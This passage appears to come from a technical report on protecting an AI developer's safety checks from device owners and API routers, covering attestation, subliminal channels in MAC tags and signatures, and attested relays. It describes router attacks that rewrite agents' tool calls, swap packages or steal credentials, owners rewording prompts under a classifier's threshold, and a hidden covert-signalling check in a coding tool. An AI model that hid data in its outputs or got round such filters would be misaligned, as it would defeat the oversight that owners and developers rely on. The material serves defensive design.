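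They conclude that access tokens need a cryptographic link to the device. A hardware key could sign every request, but Apple could then recognize the key and link a user's requests. The developer of a paid app already knows which account sent each request, so using a hardware key there would sacrifice little privacy. Looker and colleagues' draft normally requires such a link for refresh tokens, the long-lived credentials that an app exchanges for new access tokens. A thief who copied only the refresh token could not use it.

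### Leaked manufacturer keys

Leaked manufacturer keys let attackers pass off false devices as real. Until recently, factories loaded attestation keys into Android phones. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* explains that manufacturers normally encrypted these keys so that each copy worked only in its intended phone. Some did not, and anyone who obtained an unprotected key could sign convincing certificates for a modified phone with it.

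Revoking a leaked key also hurts honest customers. Manufacturers gave many phones the same key so that it would not identify any one of them, and revoking it can therefore affect a whole production batch. Google usually revokes a leaked key within several days of discovery, but it may wait if it can first give the affected phones new keys.

A-SIT Plus thinks leaked keys have "surprisingly little security impact" in most deployments. Criminals who spread banking malware, for instance, have easier methods, such as phishing. Leaked keys matter most to people who control the device and want it to pass as unmodified, and those are the people this developer is worried about. Relying partly on community reports, A-SIT Plus also describes an active trade in leaked keys, though many of the keys on sale are already revoked or soon will be.

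An attacker with a leaked key can enrol a false phone as a new device but cannot sign as a phone the server has already enrolled. GrapheneOS, which develops a security-focused version of Android, therefore recommends pairing an account with a specific phone and requiring fresh attestations from that phone. New accounts have no earlier pairing, so they remain exposed until Google revokes the key.

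### Remote key provisioning and the new root

Google's answer is to stop putting attestation keys into phones at the factory. The design documents for Google's replacement, remote key provisioning, aim for a system in which nobody outside the phone's secure components manages its private keys. Bires (2022), in *Upgrading Android Attestation*, describes the process:

1. During manufacture, the phone creates a permanent key pair. The manufacturer collects only the public half and uploads it to Google.
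2. When the phone first goes online, it creates attestation keys and signs a request for certificates with its permanent private key.
3. Google checks the request against the uploaded public key and returns certificates that generally last up to two months.
4. The phone repeats the request when its certificates expire or it runs out of keys.

Google can refuse new certificates to phones running software with a known compromise and start issuing them again once the phones are safe. It can also revoke a single phone's key. To protect privacy, the server that recognizes the phone does not see the attestation keys it is certifying, which, according to Bires, prevents Google from linking those keys to a particular phone.

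Google's documents differ on when this became compulsory. Bires expected Android 13, a later page gives Android 15, and Google's verification guide describes support in Android 15 as optional. The guide states that phones launching with Android 16 support only the new method, and that key leaks affect only the old one. That covers leaks from the factory, but an owner who broke into the phone's secure hardware would still be a threat.

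In 2026 Google also changed the root key at the top of the chain. Its guide, written before the change, told developers to trust the new root by January. The guide said phones with remote provisioning would start using the new root in February and use only that root by April 10, a date that Bayton's *Key attestation root certificate change* also gives. Older phones with factory keys cannot switch from the old root. A server therefore needs to trust both roots to accept both groups of phones.

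A-SIT Plus considers it reasonable to require remote provisioning where a service needs more assurance. If the phones have switched as planned, the developer could require it by accepting only the new root for the restricted tier. Ordinary accounts could still use either root, with the revocation list to protect against leaked keys.

### Lawful users who fail the checks

Attestation also blocks legitimate users. A phone running GrapheneOS fails Google's device verdict because Google has not certified its operating system. The GrapheneOS project lists apps that won't run for this reason and accuses them of "enforcing Google's business interests rather than security". The project has a stake in the matter, but its complaint has some force because the device verdict does not require recent security updates. A certified phone that is years behind on updates can pass, while a fully updated GrapheneOS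 phone fails.

GrapheneOS wants developers to use Android key attestation directly. The attestation certificate includes a fingerprint of the key that verified the operating system at startup. GrapheneOS publishes a signed list of its fingerprints for devices from the Pixel 6 to the Pixel 10a, and a server can accept those as well as certified systems. Accepting them gives up little protection against a dishonest owner, because an owner who modified GrapheneOS would have to sign it with a different key, which would change the fingerprint.

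The approach does not help people who build their own operating system. A server cannot tell a hobbyist from someone who has modified the system to cheat, because both can change whatever the app depends on. The approach also leaves considerable power with the platform owners. Google still decides which hardware to certify, and App Attest works only for apps with an ID registered with Apple.

Google estimated that its May 2025 changes would reduce the number of strong verdicts on Android 13 and later by about 14.5% and the number of device verdicts by about 0.4%. These are averages, and the change may have varied by app. The strong verdict began requiring a security update within the last year, so most of the phones that lost it were probably out of date rather than modified. Their owners may have had no update to install.

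Google replies that Play Integrity does not block anyone, because developers decide what to do with the verdicts. They can ask for extra verification on a less trusted phone instead of rejecting it, and any Android developer can use key attestation directly. This is true, but using the ready-made verdict takes less effort than using key attestation. GrapheneOS tells developers to keep adding fingerprints as it supports new phones, and a small company may not do that work for a small group of customers.

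The AI developer can be fairly lenient because its classifier and account rules run on the server. It could admit ordinary subscribers without attestation and require it only for the restricted tier, where a copied credential would do the most harm. Within that tier, it could accept GrapheneOS by its fingerprints and offer a separate hardware security key to approved customers who use other systems.

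## Building a channel the host can read but not change

An enrolled key lets the server recognize a protected component, but every message between the two still passes through the owner's laptop. The developer needs to know that the laptop has not altered those messages, and the owner may want to see what the component is sending. Arms-control researchers had to meet both needs during the Cold War, and their solution is still a good starting point.

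### A sensor on foreign soil

Suppose two countries agree to stop testing nuclear weapons, and one of them, the monitor, installs a sensor on the territory of the other, the host, to check. The monitor worries that the host will alter the readings to hide a test, while the host worries that the sensor will also send out secrets. Encrypting the readings would reassure the monitor, but the host could no longer see what the sensor was sending.

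*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes message authentication without secrecy, in which the host can read every message but cannot forge one. In its example, the sensor adds 16 zeros to the end of a 48-bit message and encrypts all 64 bits together. The monitor accepts only messages that decrypt to something ending in 16 zeros. Of the 2^64 possible encrypted messages, 2^48 pass, so a random forgery has a 1 in 65,536 chance of success.

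The host needs a key to read these messages. If encryption and decryption use different keys, the monitor can give the host the decryption key in advance, because the host cannot encrypt with it. If the same key does both, the monitor has to withhold it until the message has been sent, and the host has to trust the monitor until then.

Here the developer is in the monitor's position and the laptop's owner is in the host's. Simmons's scheme therefore guards against the right party, the owner, which is unusual in this field. A message authentication code (MAC) is simpler than his scheme because the message is sent unencrypted alongside its tag. The owner can read the message without a key, but cannot tell whether the tag is a real authentication tag or some other data.

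### Hidden messages in tags and signatures

A tag looks like random bits to anyone without the key, so a dishonest component could replace some of those bits with encrypted data for a colluding server to decrypt. Simmons called this a subliminal channel. A component on the laptop that appeared to report only "approved" or "refused" could use one to leak a private file, a few bytes at a time. Owners have some reason to worry, since Claude Code's hidden check for Chinese users reported its result through tiny changes in ordinary text.

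Simmons's simplest example hides a single bit. The sensor has two encryption keys, and the host's decryption key turns the output of either one into the same correct reading. The sensor uses one key to send a 0 and the other to send a 1. The host sees nothing wrong, while the monitor encrypts the reading with both keys to learn which one the sensor used. The second key doubles the number of encrypted messages that pass authentication, so a random forgery now succeeds 1 time in 32,768. In general, hiding *h* bits in an *n*-bit tag leaves *n* − *h* bits of protection against forgery.

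Digital signatures can carry hidden data without this loss. Many signature schemes use a random number, and the signer can put a secret message in its place. In ElGamal's scheme, one of Simmons's examples, everyone knows a prime *p* and a number *w*. The signer keeps a number *u* secret and publishes *w*^*u* mod *p*. To sign a message *m*, the signer picks a random *r*, computes *x* = *w*^*r* mod *p*, and finds the *y* for which

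*m* = *ux* + *ry* mod (*p* − 1).

The signature is the pair (*x*, *y*). If *r* is a hidden message, anyone who knows *u* can recover it as *r* = *y*^−1(*m* − *ux*) mod (*p* − 1). With the toy values *p* = 23, *w* = 5 and *u* = 6, signing the message 11 with the hidden message 7 gives (17, 9), which passes the public check like any other signature. The inverse of 9 modulo 22 is 5, so the receiver computes 5 × (11 − 6 × 17) mod 22 = 7.

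Anyone who can read this hidden message can also forge signatures, because both require *u*. In *Subliminal Channels in the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA)* (1993), Simmons reported that the US government's signature standard also allowed channels whose receivers did not need the signing key. These channels carry less data and take more computation.

### Letting the owner check the tags

The simplest defense is a format that leaves the component no choices. An ordinary MAC produces only one valid tag for each key and message. When a session ends, the server can give the owner that session's key, and the owner's software can recompute every tag. A tag that contained hidden data would not match the recomputed one.

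The other parts of the message have to be predictable too. If the component picked a random 16-byte session number, it could hide 16 bytes of data in every session, whereas a number that always goes up by one leaves no room for hidden data. Simmons's host compares each decrypted message with what it expected. The laptop's owner can make the same comparison only if the component sends fixed phrases rather than free text.

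Disclosing the key lets the owner detect hidden data, but only after it has been sent. Simmons warns that this delay may be an unacceptable risk when the message is very long. Sessions of an hour or less would reduce that risk. The server also has to stop accepting messages under a key before disclosing it, because the owner can use the disclosed key to forge any number of them.

*Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* (Desmedt, 1988) describes a way to remove most hidden data before it leaves. The sensor proves that a message is authentic by answering random questions from the monitor. A third party, called an active warden, sits between them and mixes its own random numbers into the sensor's answers. The monitor can still verify the answers, but the mixing destroys anything hidden in the sensor's numbers. The sensor can still signal one bit by deliberately making the exchange fail,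 but the warden will notice.

Desmedt suggests that the host country could act as the warden, so the owner's software could fill that role on the laptop. His method does not cover signals hidden in timing, for which he refers to earlier work by Simmons. Desmedt's method also requires several rounds of questions per message and a component that supports the protocol. Disclosing keys is more practical for the laptop because it works with an ordinary MAC.

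### A message format for the laptop

Suppose the laptop's protected component contains the mediator that decides whether the model may delete local files. The server sends it commands and it sends back replies. Every message carries the tag

*t* = MAC(*k*, direction ‖ session ‖ counter ‖ length ‖ body).

The direction is one byte that marks the message as a command or a reply. The session field joins a random number from the server to the component's count of its sessions. The counter goes up by one with each command, and a reply repeats the counter of the command it answers. The length is the number of bytes in the body.

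The server and the component both compute a new key *k* for each session from a long-lived device key and the session field. The server's random number prevents the laptop from replaying an old session to the server, and the component's count prevents the laptop from replaying one to the component. The count must survive restarts, and the owner must not be able to reset it.

| Attack | What the laptop does | Field that exposes it |
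|---|---|---|
| Reflection | Returns the server's own message as if the component had sent it | Direction |
| Replay from an old session | Resends yesterday's "approved" | Session |
| Replay within a session | Answers command 8 with the approval of command 7 | Counter |
| Reordering | Delivers command 9 before command 8 | Counter |
| Truncation | Shortens "delete /home/ana/old" to "delete /home/ana" | Length |

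If the laptop edits any of these fields, the tag no longer matches. Before acting on a message, the receiver checks the tag, then compares the direction, session and counter with the values it expects. If either check fails, it closes the session.

A sound MAC over the whole body would catch the shortened command even without a length field. The receiver uses the length to find where the body ends, and including it prevents two different messages from producing the same bytes. If the body contains several parts of varying size, each part needs its own length. Otherwise "delete" followed by "draft" would have the same tag as "deleted" followed by "raft".

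The laptop can still drop the last message of a session, and the counter will not reveal the gap because no later message follows it. Each session therefore needs a tagged closing message with the number of commands the session contained. If that message or any reply fails to arrive in time, the server should assume the component did not approve the action.

### The chance of guessing a tag

Without the key, the laptop's owner can only guess. An ideal *t*-bit tag has 2^*t* equally likely values, so one guess succeeds with probability 1/2^*t*. The probability that at least one of *q* guesses succeeds is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, *q*/2^*t*. For a million guesses, this gives:

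| Tag length | Chance of at least one forgery |
|---|---|
| 32 bits | about 0.00023 |
| 64 bits | about 5 × 10^−14 |
| 128 bits | about 3 × 10^−33 |

A 32-bit tag may be too short, because a program that tries 1,000 tags per second would make 2^32 guesses in about 50 days. If a forgery on any one laptop would do harm, the developer also has to count guesses across all laptops. For example, a hundred thousand owners making ten guesses each would make a million guesses in total. Closing the session after a bad tag slows guessing considerably, because the attacker then needs the server to open a new session for each attempt.

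A 128-bit tag adds only 16 bytes to a message, so there is little reason to use a shorter one on a laptop. The calculation assumes that the key stays secret and that the MAC has no weakness. With a tag that long, stealing the key is far easier than guessing a valid tag.

### The protocol in secure elements

GlobalPlatform, an industry body that writes standards for secure chips, has published a similar protocol for secure elements. Card issuers use it to load data onto a card through equipment that they may not trust, so the distrust is much the same as the developer's. (GlobalPlatform's documents use "host" for the remote party that sends the commands, which here is the developer's server.) GlobalPlatform's *Secure Channel Protocol '03'* (2019) opens a session as follows:

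1. The server sends the secure element a challenge.
2. The element creates its own challenge and derives session keys from both challenges and its long-lived keys. It returns its challenge with a short proof that it has the right keys.
3. The server derives the same session keys, checks the proof and sends back a proof of its own. This message has a tag and states what protection the session will use.
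4. The element checks the proof and the tag, and then applies that protection to the rest of the session.

The laptop cannot lower the protection without detection because the tag covers the server's choice of protection. The server can request tags alone or tags with encryption, but never encryption without tags, so Simmons's readable channel is available as a standard setting, tags alone.

The protocol links command tags in a chain instead of using a visible counter. Each command's tag covers the previous command's tag and the command itself, so *t*ᵢ = MAC(*k*, *t*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *m*ᵢ). If the laptop drops or swaps a command, the next tag fails verification. A reply's tag covers the tag of the command it answers, and replies use a separate key to prevent reflection attacks.

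Tags on replies are optional, so the developer has to choose a chip that supports them. Error replies never carry a tag, even when other replies do. A hostile laptop could therefore replace "file deleted" with an invented error, and the server might repeat a command that had already worked. The server should treat an untagged error as a missing reply. In the laptop format above, the component would tag its errors too.

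The original version shortened its tags to 64 bits. GlobalPlatform later added a mode with full 128-bit tags on the advice of its security task force. GlobalPlatform's *Secure Channel Protocol '04'* (2024), a newer design first released in 2023, lets the two ends choose among several algorithms and use tags without encryption.

Products may support less than the standard allows. YubiKey security keys, for example, always use both tags and encryption on this channel, according to Yubico's *Secure Channel Protocol (SCP03 and SCP11) Specifics*. A developer who wanted the readable setting would need a different chip.

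Yubico also describes an agent on the user's computer that fetches the channel keys from a management server and opens the session from that computer. This is reasonable if the customer trusts the computer, but here it would give the channel keys to the laptop's owner. The developer's server would instead have to create and check the tags itself and use the laptop only to carry them.

### Shared keys and signatures

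With a MAC, the server has to be able to produce the same key as the laptop's component, so an intruder who steals these keys from the server can forge messages from every laptop. Signatures avoid this risk because the server needs only public keys to check the components' replies, and public keys can't be used to forge them.

A MAC is also poor evidence in a dispute. Suppose a customer denies approving the deletion of a company archive, and the developer produces an approval with a valid tag. The developer could have made that tag itself. A signature is more convincing if the private key has never left the customer's component, although the customer could still blame malware for the approval.

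Treaty monitoring has the same difficulty when many countries need to check the data. The Sandia report *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommends public-key authentication in that case. Draelos's *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* advises using it for commands sent to the stations too. For the laptop developer, signatures would let a cloud platform that resells the model check approvals without being able to forge them.

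Simmons eventually proposed a chain of authentication channels, one supplied by each party, so that each party has to trust only its own part (*How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*). All the data stays readable, and an undetectable forgery would require every party to cooperate. On a company laptop, the developer's component and a system run by the employer could both authenticate each approval, so that neither side could forge one alone.

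Signatures that anyone can check may reveal more than the parties want. Mukhortova and Afonin, in *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data*, discuss treaty-inspection signatures that only chosen parties can verify. One type would let the treaty organization's servers and the inspected country check the data. An employer might prefer this type for approvals that name confidential files.

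The owner can check a signature without waiting for the developer to disclose a key. However, schemes like ElGamal's use a random number that can carry hidden data. A few schemes allow only one valid signature per message, and those are best if the owner is worried about leaks. For most traffic, a MAC with disclosed session keys is enough, and the component could add a signature to approvals that might lead to a dispute.

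### One key per device

The simplest way to set up shared keys is to put the same key in every device. If that key leaked, the developer would have to cut off honest customers too, as with Android's shared factory keys.

The developer can give each device its own key without making the server store a separate secret for every laptop. The developer keeps a master key *K* and computes each device's key as *k*ᵢ = KDF(*K*, *label* ‖ *ID*ᵢ), where KDF is a key derivation function, which produces new keys from an existing one. *ID*ᵢ identifies the device, and the label gives the key's purpose, so a device gets different keys for tags and for encryption. The server recomputes *k*ᵢ when device *i* connects. An owner who extracts *k*ᵢ cannot use it to compute *K* or another device's key.

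Yubico's security keys normally ship with default channel keys, but a customer placing a bulk order can generate a master key and send it securely to Yubico. Yubico then computes each device's keys from the master key, the device's identifier and a label, loads them, and destroys its copy of the master key. The customer can later replace the derived keys with random ones.

The master key is now the most valuable secret in the system, because anyone who steals it can compute every device key. The developer can keep it in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant machine that derives the device keys without releasing *K*. Using several master keys also limits the damage if one is stolen. NXP, which makes chips for smart cards, notes that different sets of keys on a card can have different master keys. The laptop developer could also use a new master key for every thousand laptops, so that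 a stolen key would expose at most a thousand of them.

Giving each device its own random keys removes the need for a master key, but the developer then has to store and protect a database of those keys. Yubico's newer firmware also supports SCP11, which uses public-key pairs as its long-lived keys.

### Readable or encrypted traffic

Some industries have long preferred readable messages. Desmedt noted in 1988 that international banks were often forbidden to encrypt their messages, and that authentication without hidden data would give them some security without alarming the countries they worked in. *TLS 1.3 Authentication and Integrity-Only Cipher Suites* (Cam-Winget and Visoky, 2022) defines a form of TLS that adds authentication tags to messages but doesn't encrypt them. One of its examples is a railway controller that sets the position of a track. The position doesn't need to be secret,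 but an altered command could derail a train, and investigators may need to read the recorded commands after an accident.

The laptop's owner has similar reasons to want readable messages. A company may have to show that no customer records left its machines, and an individual may not trust the developer. Readable messages with a fixed format let them check what is being sent themselves.

The IETF does not endorse Cam-Winget and Visoky's approach. They require it to be off by default and forbid its use for data that needs confidentiality, such as access tokens. Because their examples mostly involve outside attackers and trustworthy equipment at both ends, the examples do not settle what to do when the attacker owns one end.

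The component can add an authentication tag to each message without encrypting it. The app can then send the message to the server over ordinary TLS, which hides it from outsiders but not from the owner.

Malware on the laptop can read whatever the owner can, including model outputs that pass through the channel. Encrypting those outputs all the way to the component offers little protection if the app then displays them on the screen. Encryption is more useful for secrets that never need to leave the component, such as the password for a company mail account.

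Readable messages also expose the safety layer's decisions. If the component reported "blocked, score 0.81, limit 0.80", an owner who wanted the forbidden output could reword the prompt until the score fell below the limit. The component should therefore report only "blocked". The owner can still learn something by trial and error, but each attempt reveals less.

Encryption makes it much harder for the owner to check for leaks, because an encrypted body can contain anything. The developer can limit this by encrypting only a few documented message types, each with a fixed size.

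The developer could also encrypt the traffic and give the owner the encryption key but not the MAC key. The owner could then read messages but not forge them, and a relay could do neither. The '03' protocol's design would allow this because it uses separate keys for encryption and tags. This approach would not work with AES-GCM, one of the algorithms in the '04' protocol, because AES-GCM uses the same key for both.

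Readable messages are the better default for the file-deletion mediator. Its commands and verdicts contain little the owner does not already know, and the owner has good reason to check them.

### Who wrote the message

A valid tag on a reply proves that it came from something holding the component's key. If the key has never left the component, the component sent the reply and the laptop has not changed it. The tag cannot show where the component got the text.

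This is less of a problem for a treaty sensor because it makes its own measurements. Sandia National Laboratories (2019) describes monitoring devices, including cameras and door switches, that sign data at the source and number each message. Their enclosure destroys the private key if it detects tampering. Even so, Simmons's later paper assumes that the host will try to deceive the monitor only by manipulating the data, not by interfering with the sensor.

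The laptop's component receives most of its text from the host, so it would put a valid tag on a reseller's prompt or a faked approval from an edited app. Even if the owner typed every word, they might have copied them from a web page containing a prompt injection.

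## Choosing and securing a relay between device and model

Customers often reach an AI model through another company's service rather than the developer's. An API router is a relay that offers models from several developers through one address and one account. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) say in *What the Middleman Delivers* that customers use these services for lower prices, easier payment or models that are unavailable in their region. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* that OpenRouter, a large router, offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers. The developer may have no influence over which router a customer picks, but the router can still undermine the developer's safety layer.

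### Why a router can read and rewrite everything

An ordinary router ends the laptop's encrypted connection and opens another one:

1. The laptop app opens a TLS connection to the router, which proves its identity with its own certificate.
2. The router decrypts the request, checks the customer's account and picks one of its own accounts with a model provider.
3. The router opens a second TLS connection, to the provider, and sends the request under that account.
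4. The router decrypts the answer, counts the tokens for billing, and encrypts the answer again for the laptop.

The connections from the device to the router and from the router to the model are both valid, but each protects data only on its own part of the route. The router holds the prompt, the answer and any passwords they contain in plain text. If the model proposes a command that installs a software package, the router can substitute a malicious package with a similar name. The app cannot detect the substitution because the command it receives is still properly formed.

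Fu and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode with 400 malicious alterations, and none of these coding agents stopped them without extra safeguards. A list of permitted actions and a review by a second model helped only partly.

### How often routers misbehave

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, looked for such behavior in 28 paid routers, bought through Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and 400 free ones from public communities. They found that:

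- one paid router and eight free ones put malicious code into their answers
- two routers did so only under certain conditions, which makes the behavior harder to catch
- 17 routers touched Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait
- one took cryptocurrency from a wallet whose private key the researchers had exposed.

About 2% of the routers tested injected code. The true share could be higher, since a router that waits for a particular trigger may behave normally throughout a test. However, the sample came from marketplaces and free lists, so the figure is weak evidence about established commercial services.

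An honest router can also become dangerous if it buys capacity from a dishonest one or uses stolen keys. To study this, Liu and colleagues leaked an OpenAI key and set up poorly secured decoy relays. Strangers generated 100 million tokens with the key. The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already running without asking for approval, so a malicious relay could have made it run commands immediately.

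In a smaller study, Wu and colleagues tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 and confirmed no injected code in 3,332 responses. Their selection favored services with English websites and ordinary payment methods, and their harmless test requests might not have triggered an attack. The result is compatible with that of Liu and colleagues, who found injected code in 2.1% of the relays they sampled. At that rate, a random group of 20 would include no such relays about 65% of the time.

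Wu and colleagues did find other problems. Four relays returned tool calls that the request had disabled, although none did when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests, and at least one charged for the extra tokens. Seven of the ten cheaper relays and two of the ten others gave answers that differed measurably from the official model's. A cheaper substitute model could explain this, but so could changed settings or hidden instructions.

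Filters on the customer's machine offer only partial protection. Crosley's *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* summarizes Liu and colleagues' tests of a filter that blocks any command outside a fixed policy. The filter stopped every injection in their standard test, but an attacker who knew how it worked got past it every time.

### AEGIS

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes AEGIS, a router whose operator cannot read the traffic. The client does not trust the operator, who controls the server that hosts the router. The design assumes that the model provider is honest and requires no changes from it.

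AEGIS uses an enclave on that server to terminate the client's TLS connection, forward messages and hold the list of allowed destination addresses. Login, account selection, billing and the management interface stay on the host. An enclave containing the whole router would also hide the text, but its code would be too large and change too often for customers to check.

A request goes through these steps:

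1. Before first use, the client reviews the relay's source code, builds it and stores the resulting measurement. The client also checks that the operator has signed the release and entered it in a public log, which makes it hard to give one customer a secretly altered version.
2. At the start of a session, a small program on the client's machine, called the sidecar, sends the enclave a nonce. The enclave returns an attestation that covers the nonce, its measurement and a hash of its TLS certificate.
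3. The sidecar compares these values with what it expects and checks that debugging is off. If anything is wrong, it sends no text at all.
4. Once the sidecar has sent the request, the enclave gives the host the customer's router credential. The host replies with the name of a provider, the name of an approved route and the provider credential to use.
5. The enclave looks up the route in its own list and sends the request text, unchanged, to the address it finds there. The list is part of the measured image, so the host cannot add an address without changing the measurement.
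6. The enclave passes the answer back unchanged and tells the host only the token counts, the timing and whether the request succeeded. The host uses the counts for billing.

Step 2 ties the attestation to the certificate, so it relies on the enclave's private key staying secret. Sardar and colleagues objected to designs of this kind because such a key might leak. Xie and colleagues assume that the hardware is sound and exclude physical attacks. That is reasonable for their prototype, which runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, because a router operator who rents a cloud server has no physical access to it.

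### What the tests of AEGIS found

Xie and colleagues tried the four attacks that Liu and colleagues defined: rewriting a tool call, swapping a software package, rewriting only when a trigger appears, and copying secrets. All four succeeded against an ordinary router. They failed against AEGIS, as expected, because they require readable text and the AEGIS host has none.

The results of the other tests were less predictable. When the host named an unknown route, the enclave refused the request. When the host recorded a different model from the one the client had requested, the enclave still sent the client's choice. The connection failed when a certificate changed after the sidecar had checked it. The researchers also captured the host's network traffic during a live answer and found only encrypted data.

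The researchers modeled the protocol in ProVerif, the tool that exposed the flaws in early attestation, and it confirmed all the security properties they specified. They then tried six versions of the protocol, each with one check removed, and at least one proof failed in every version. The proofs assume that the enclave's code passes on every byte unchanged. The researchers tested that assumption with difficult inputs, such as images and unusual tool calls, but did not prove it.

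Customers therefore have to rely on their review of the code, so its size matters. The trusted path has 851 lines. By a broader count, AEGIS has 1,236 lines, compared with 10,434 for the nearest open-source alternative.

To find out whether customers could realistically check this code, the researchers planted ten faults, one at a time, and asked two coding agents to look for them. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. Neither agent reported a fault in the clean version. One of the faults Codex missed was a mismatch in the destination address, one of the main things the audit is supposed to protect. The test was small, and a malicious operator would try harder to hide a fault, so the researchers treat the result only as early evidence that agents can review a relay this small.

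The relay adds a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same code takes 3.7 milliseconds when run as an ordinary program, so the protection adds about 2 milliseconds. The delay grows with the size of the request, to 52 milliseconds for one megabyte and 183 for four. Opening a session takes another 12 milliseconds. In the tests with real providers, requests typically took about a second, so few customers would notice the delay.

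### What the host still learns

The AEGIS host can still see which account sent each request, which provider received it, how long the request and answer were, and when each part of the answer arrived. Models usually send their answers in small pieces, and encryption hides what each piece contains but not its length. Xie and colleagues cite earlier research in which an observer reconstructed text from the sequence of lengths.

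A router operator is in a better position than an outside eavesdropper to infer text from the lengths of its pieces, because the operator handles every connection and can send requests through its own provider accounts to learn which lengths go with which text. Padding each piece to a standard size inside the enclave, which AEGIS does not yet do, would hide the lengths, and the host could not switch the padding off.

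The host can also delay or drop requests, and it keeps the billing records, which AEGIS does not protect. But AEGIS makes overcharging easier to detect, because answers arrive unchanged and a customer can compare the bill with any token count the provider included in each answer.

### Checking before sending

Some other routers with enclaves return a signed receipt with each answer. The client can check the signature to see whether the expected code handled the exchange. If the check fails, the client can discard the answer, but the wrong program has already read the prompt and any passwords in it. AEGIS avoids this because the sidecar checks the enclave before the prompt is sent.

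Streaming makes a late check even riskier. Suppose the model's answer takes ten seconds to arrive and includes a command after two seconds, which a coding agent may run immediately. If the signature covers the whole answer, the agent cannot check it until the answer is complete, when an altered command could have been running for eight seconds. With AEGIS, the encrypted connection protects each piece separately, so the agent can check each one as it arrives.

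AEGIS also forwards the end-of-answer marker only if the provider sent it, so a host that cuts an answer short cannot make it look complete. The host can still interrupt the agent after the first few commands have run, so actions that belong together should not start until all of them have arrived.

Checking first also leaves less room for mistakes, because the sidecar either opens the connection or refuses. A client that must complete several manual steps after each answer may skip one and proceed as if it had completed them all.

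One advantage of receipts is that the client can save them and show them to someone else later. Xie and colleagues suggest adding them to AEGIS for customers who need such a record, with a fresh nonce from the client in each one. The receipts would supplement the first check instead of replacing it.

### Secure Minions and encryption all the way to the model

AEGIS has to decrypt messages in the middle because ordinary providers do not run their models in enclaves that a client can check. If the model itself runs in a TEE, the client can encrypt its prompt all the way to the model, and nothing in between needs to read it.

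*Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré) describes a Stanford prototype of this kind, the Secure Minions chat protocol. The laptop and the TEE first agree on a new session key. Before the laptop sends any text, the server must prove that its AMD processor and Nvidia H100 graphics chip are genuine and in their protected modes, and that it is running the expected virtual machine. Each message after that is encrypted and carries a counter that exposes replays, and only the TEE can decrypt the prompts.

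The initial check adds between two and six seconds to each chat. After that, the slowdown depends mainly on the size of the model. Averaged over different numbers of simultaneous requests, the protection reduced the number of requests handled per second by 22% for a model with 3 billion parameters but only 0.3% for one with 32 billion. Calculation takes up most of the running time in larger models, so encrypting the data that moves between the chips slows them less.

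Biderman and colleagues trust the chip makers and the user's laptop, but not the cloud company or the data center's operators. Their prototype still requires users to trust Microsoft's Azure cloud, because it runs there with virtual machine software that outsiders cannot inspect. Nobody has audited the code, and the researchers advise against using it for real services.

This approach would keep routers and cloud staff from reading the prompts of the laptop app's customers. The app's developer would have to run its model in a TEE and publish enough about the software for customers to check it. A router that only resells somebody else's model cannot do this alone, and AEGIS addresses that case.

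### Relays that hide the user's address

A service that receives a prompt normally sees the internet address it came from, even if nobody can read the prompt on the way. Apple and Google use relays to hide this address. In Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the device encrypts its request for a small group of servers whose software it has checked. It then sends the request through an outside company's relay, using a protocol called Oblivious HTTP. The relay sees the user's address but cannot read the request, which reaches Apple's servers showing only the relay's address.

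The split also makes it harder for an attacker who controls one of Apple's servers to obtain a particular user's requests. Apple's load balancer, which distributes the requests, has no information about who sent them, so it cannot direct that user's requests to the compromised server. According to Apple, an attacker would have to compromise both the load balancer and the relay to steer requests by address.

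Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, point out that the relay hides the user's address only as long as Apple and the relay's operator do not share address information. Cryptography cannot prevent them from sharing it, and a user cannot check whether they do. Hiding the address is also of little use if something else in the request identifies the sender. The researchers found a value in Apple's access tokens that can show which requests came from the same device, though Apple gives the information needed to do this only to the server that processes the request.

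Google's Private AI Compute also uses relays run by other companies. Fastly, which operates relays for Google and has an interest in presenting the system well, says that no single party should have both the user's identity and the content of the request. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that NCC Group, an outside security company, examined the relay and found a timing leak that could identify users under some conditions. Google considered the risk low because so many people use the system at once.

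These relays protect users from the company that runs the model, so they do little for a developer who distrusts its users. They can also make abuse harder to find. Anthropic used IP addresses as part of its evidence against the distillation accounts, and a relay that hid those addresses would have removed that evidence. Customers of a paid service would gain little privacy from such a relay, because their accounts already identify them.

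### Comparing the relays

| Who carries the messages | Can read | Can change undetected | Can block | Can link to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of an ordinary router | Everything | Everything, including tool calls | Any request, chosen by its content | The customer's account and address, together with every prompt |
| Host of an AEGIS router | Lengths, timing and token counts | The choice among approved accounts and routes, and the billing records | Any request, but without knowing the text | The customer's account and address, but not the text |
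| Cloud host in the full Secure Minions design | Lengths and timing | Nothing in the messages | Any connection | The customer's address, but not the text |
| Address-hiding relay | Lengths and timing | Nothing in the messages | Any connection, chosen by address | The user's address, but not the request |
| The owner's laptop, carrying tagged messages for a protected component | Everything the developer leaves unencrypted | Nothing between the component and the server, but anything the app gives the component | Any message | The owner already knows who is using it |

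A direct connection to the developer's server is the simplest choice because it removes the router. If a company insists on a router, for example to manage its spending, an attested one like AEGIS offers much better protection than an ordinary one.

However, AEGIS does not identify the customer to the developer. The enclave sends requests under the router's own accounts and removes the customer's router credential, so requests from many customers can appear to come from one. A device signature like the one the app creates after enrolment could provide the missing identification. The app would have to put the signature in the request body, which AEGIS passes on unchanged, because the enclave forwards only certain headers (labels attached to a request) and might drop a signature placed there. The provider's interface would also have to accept the extra field.

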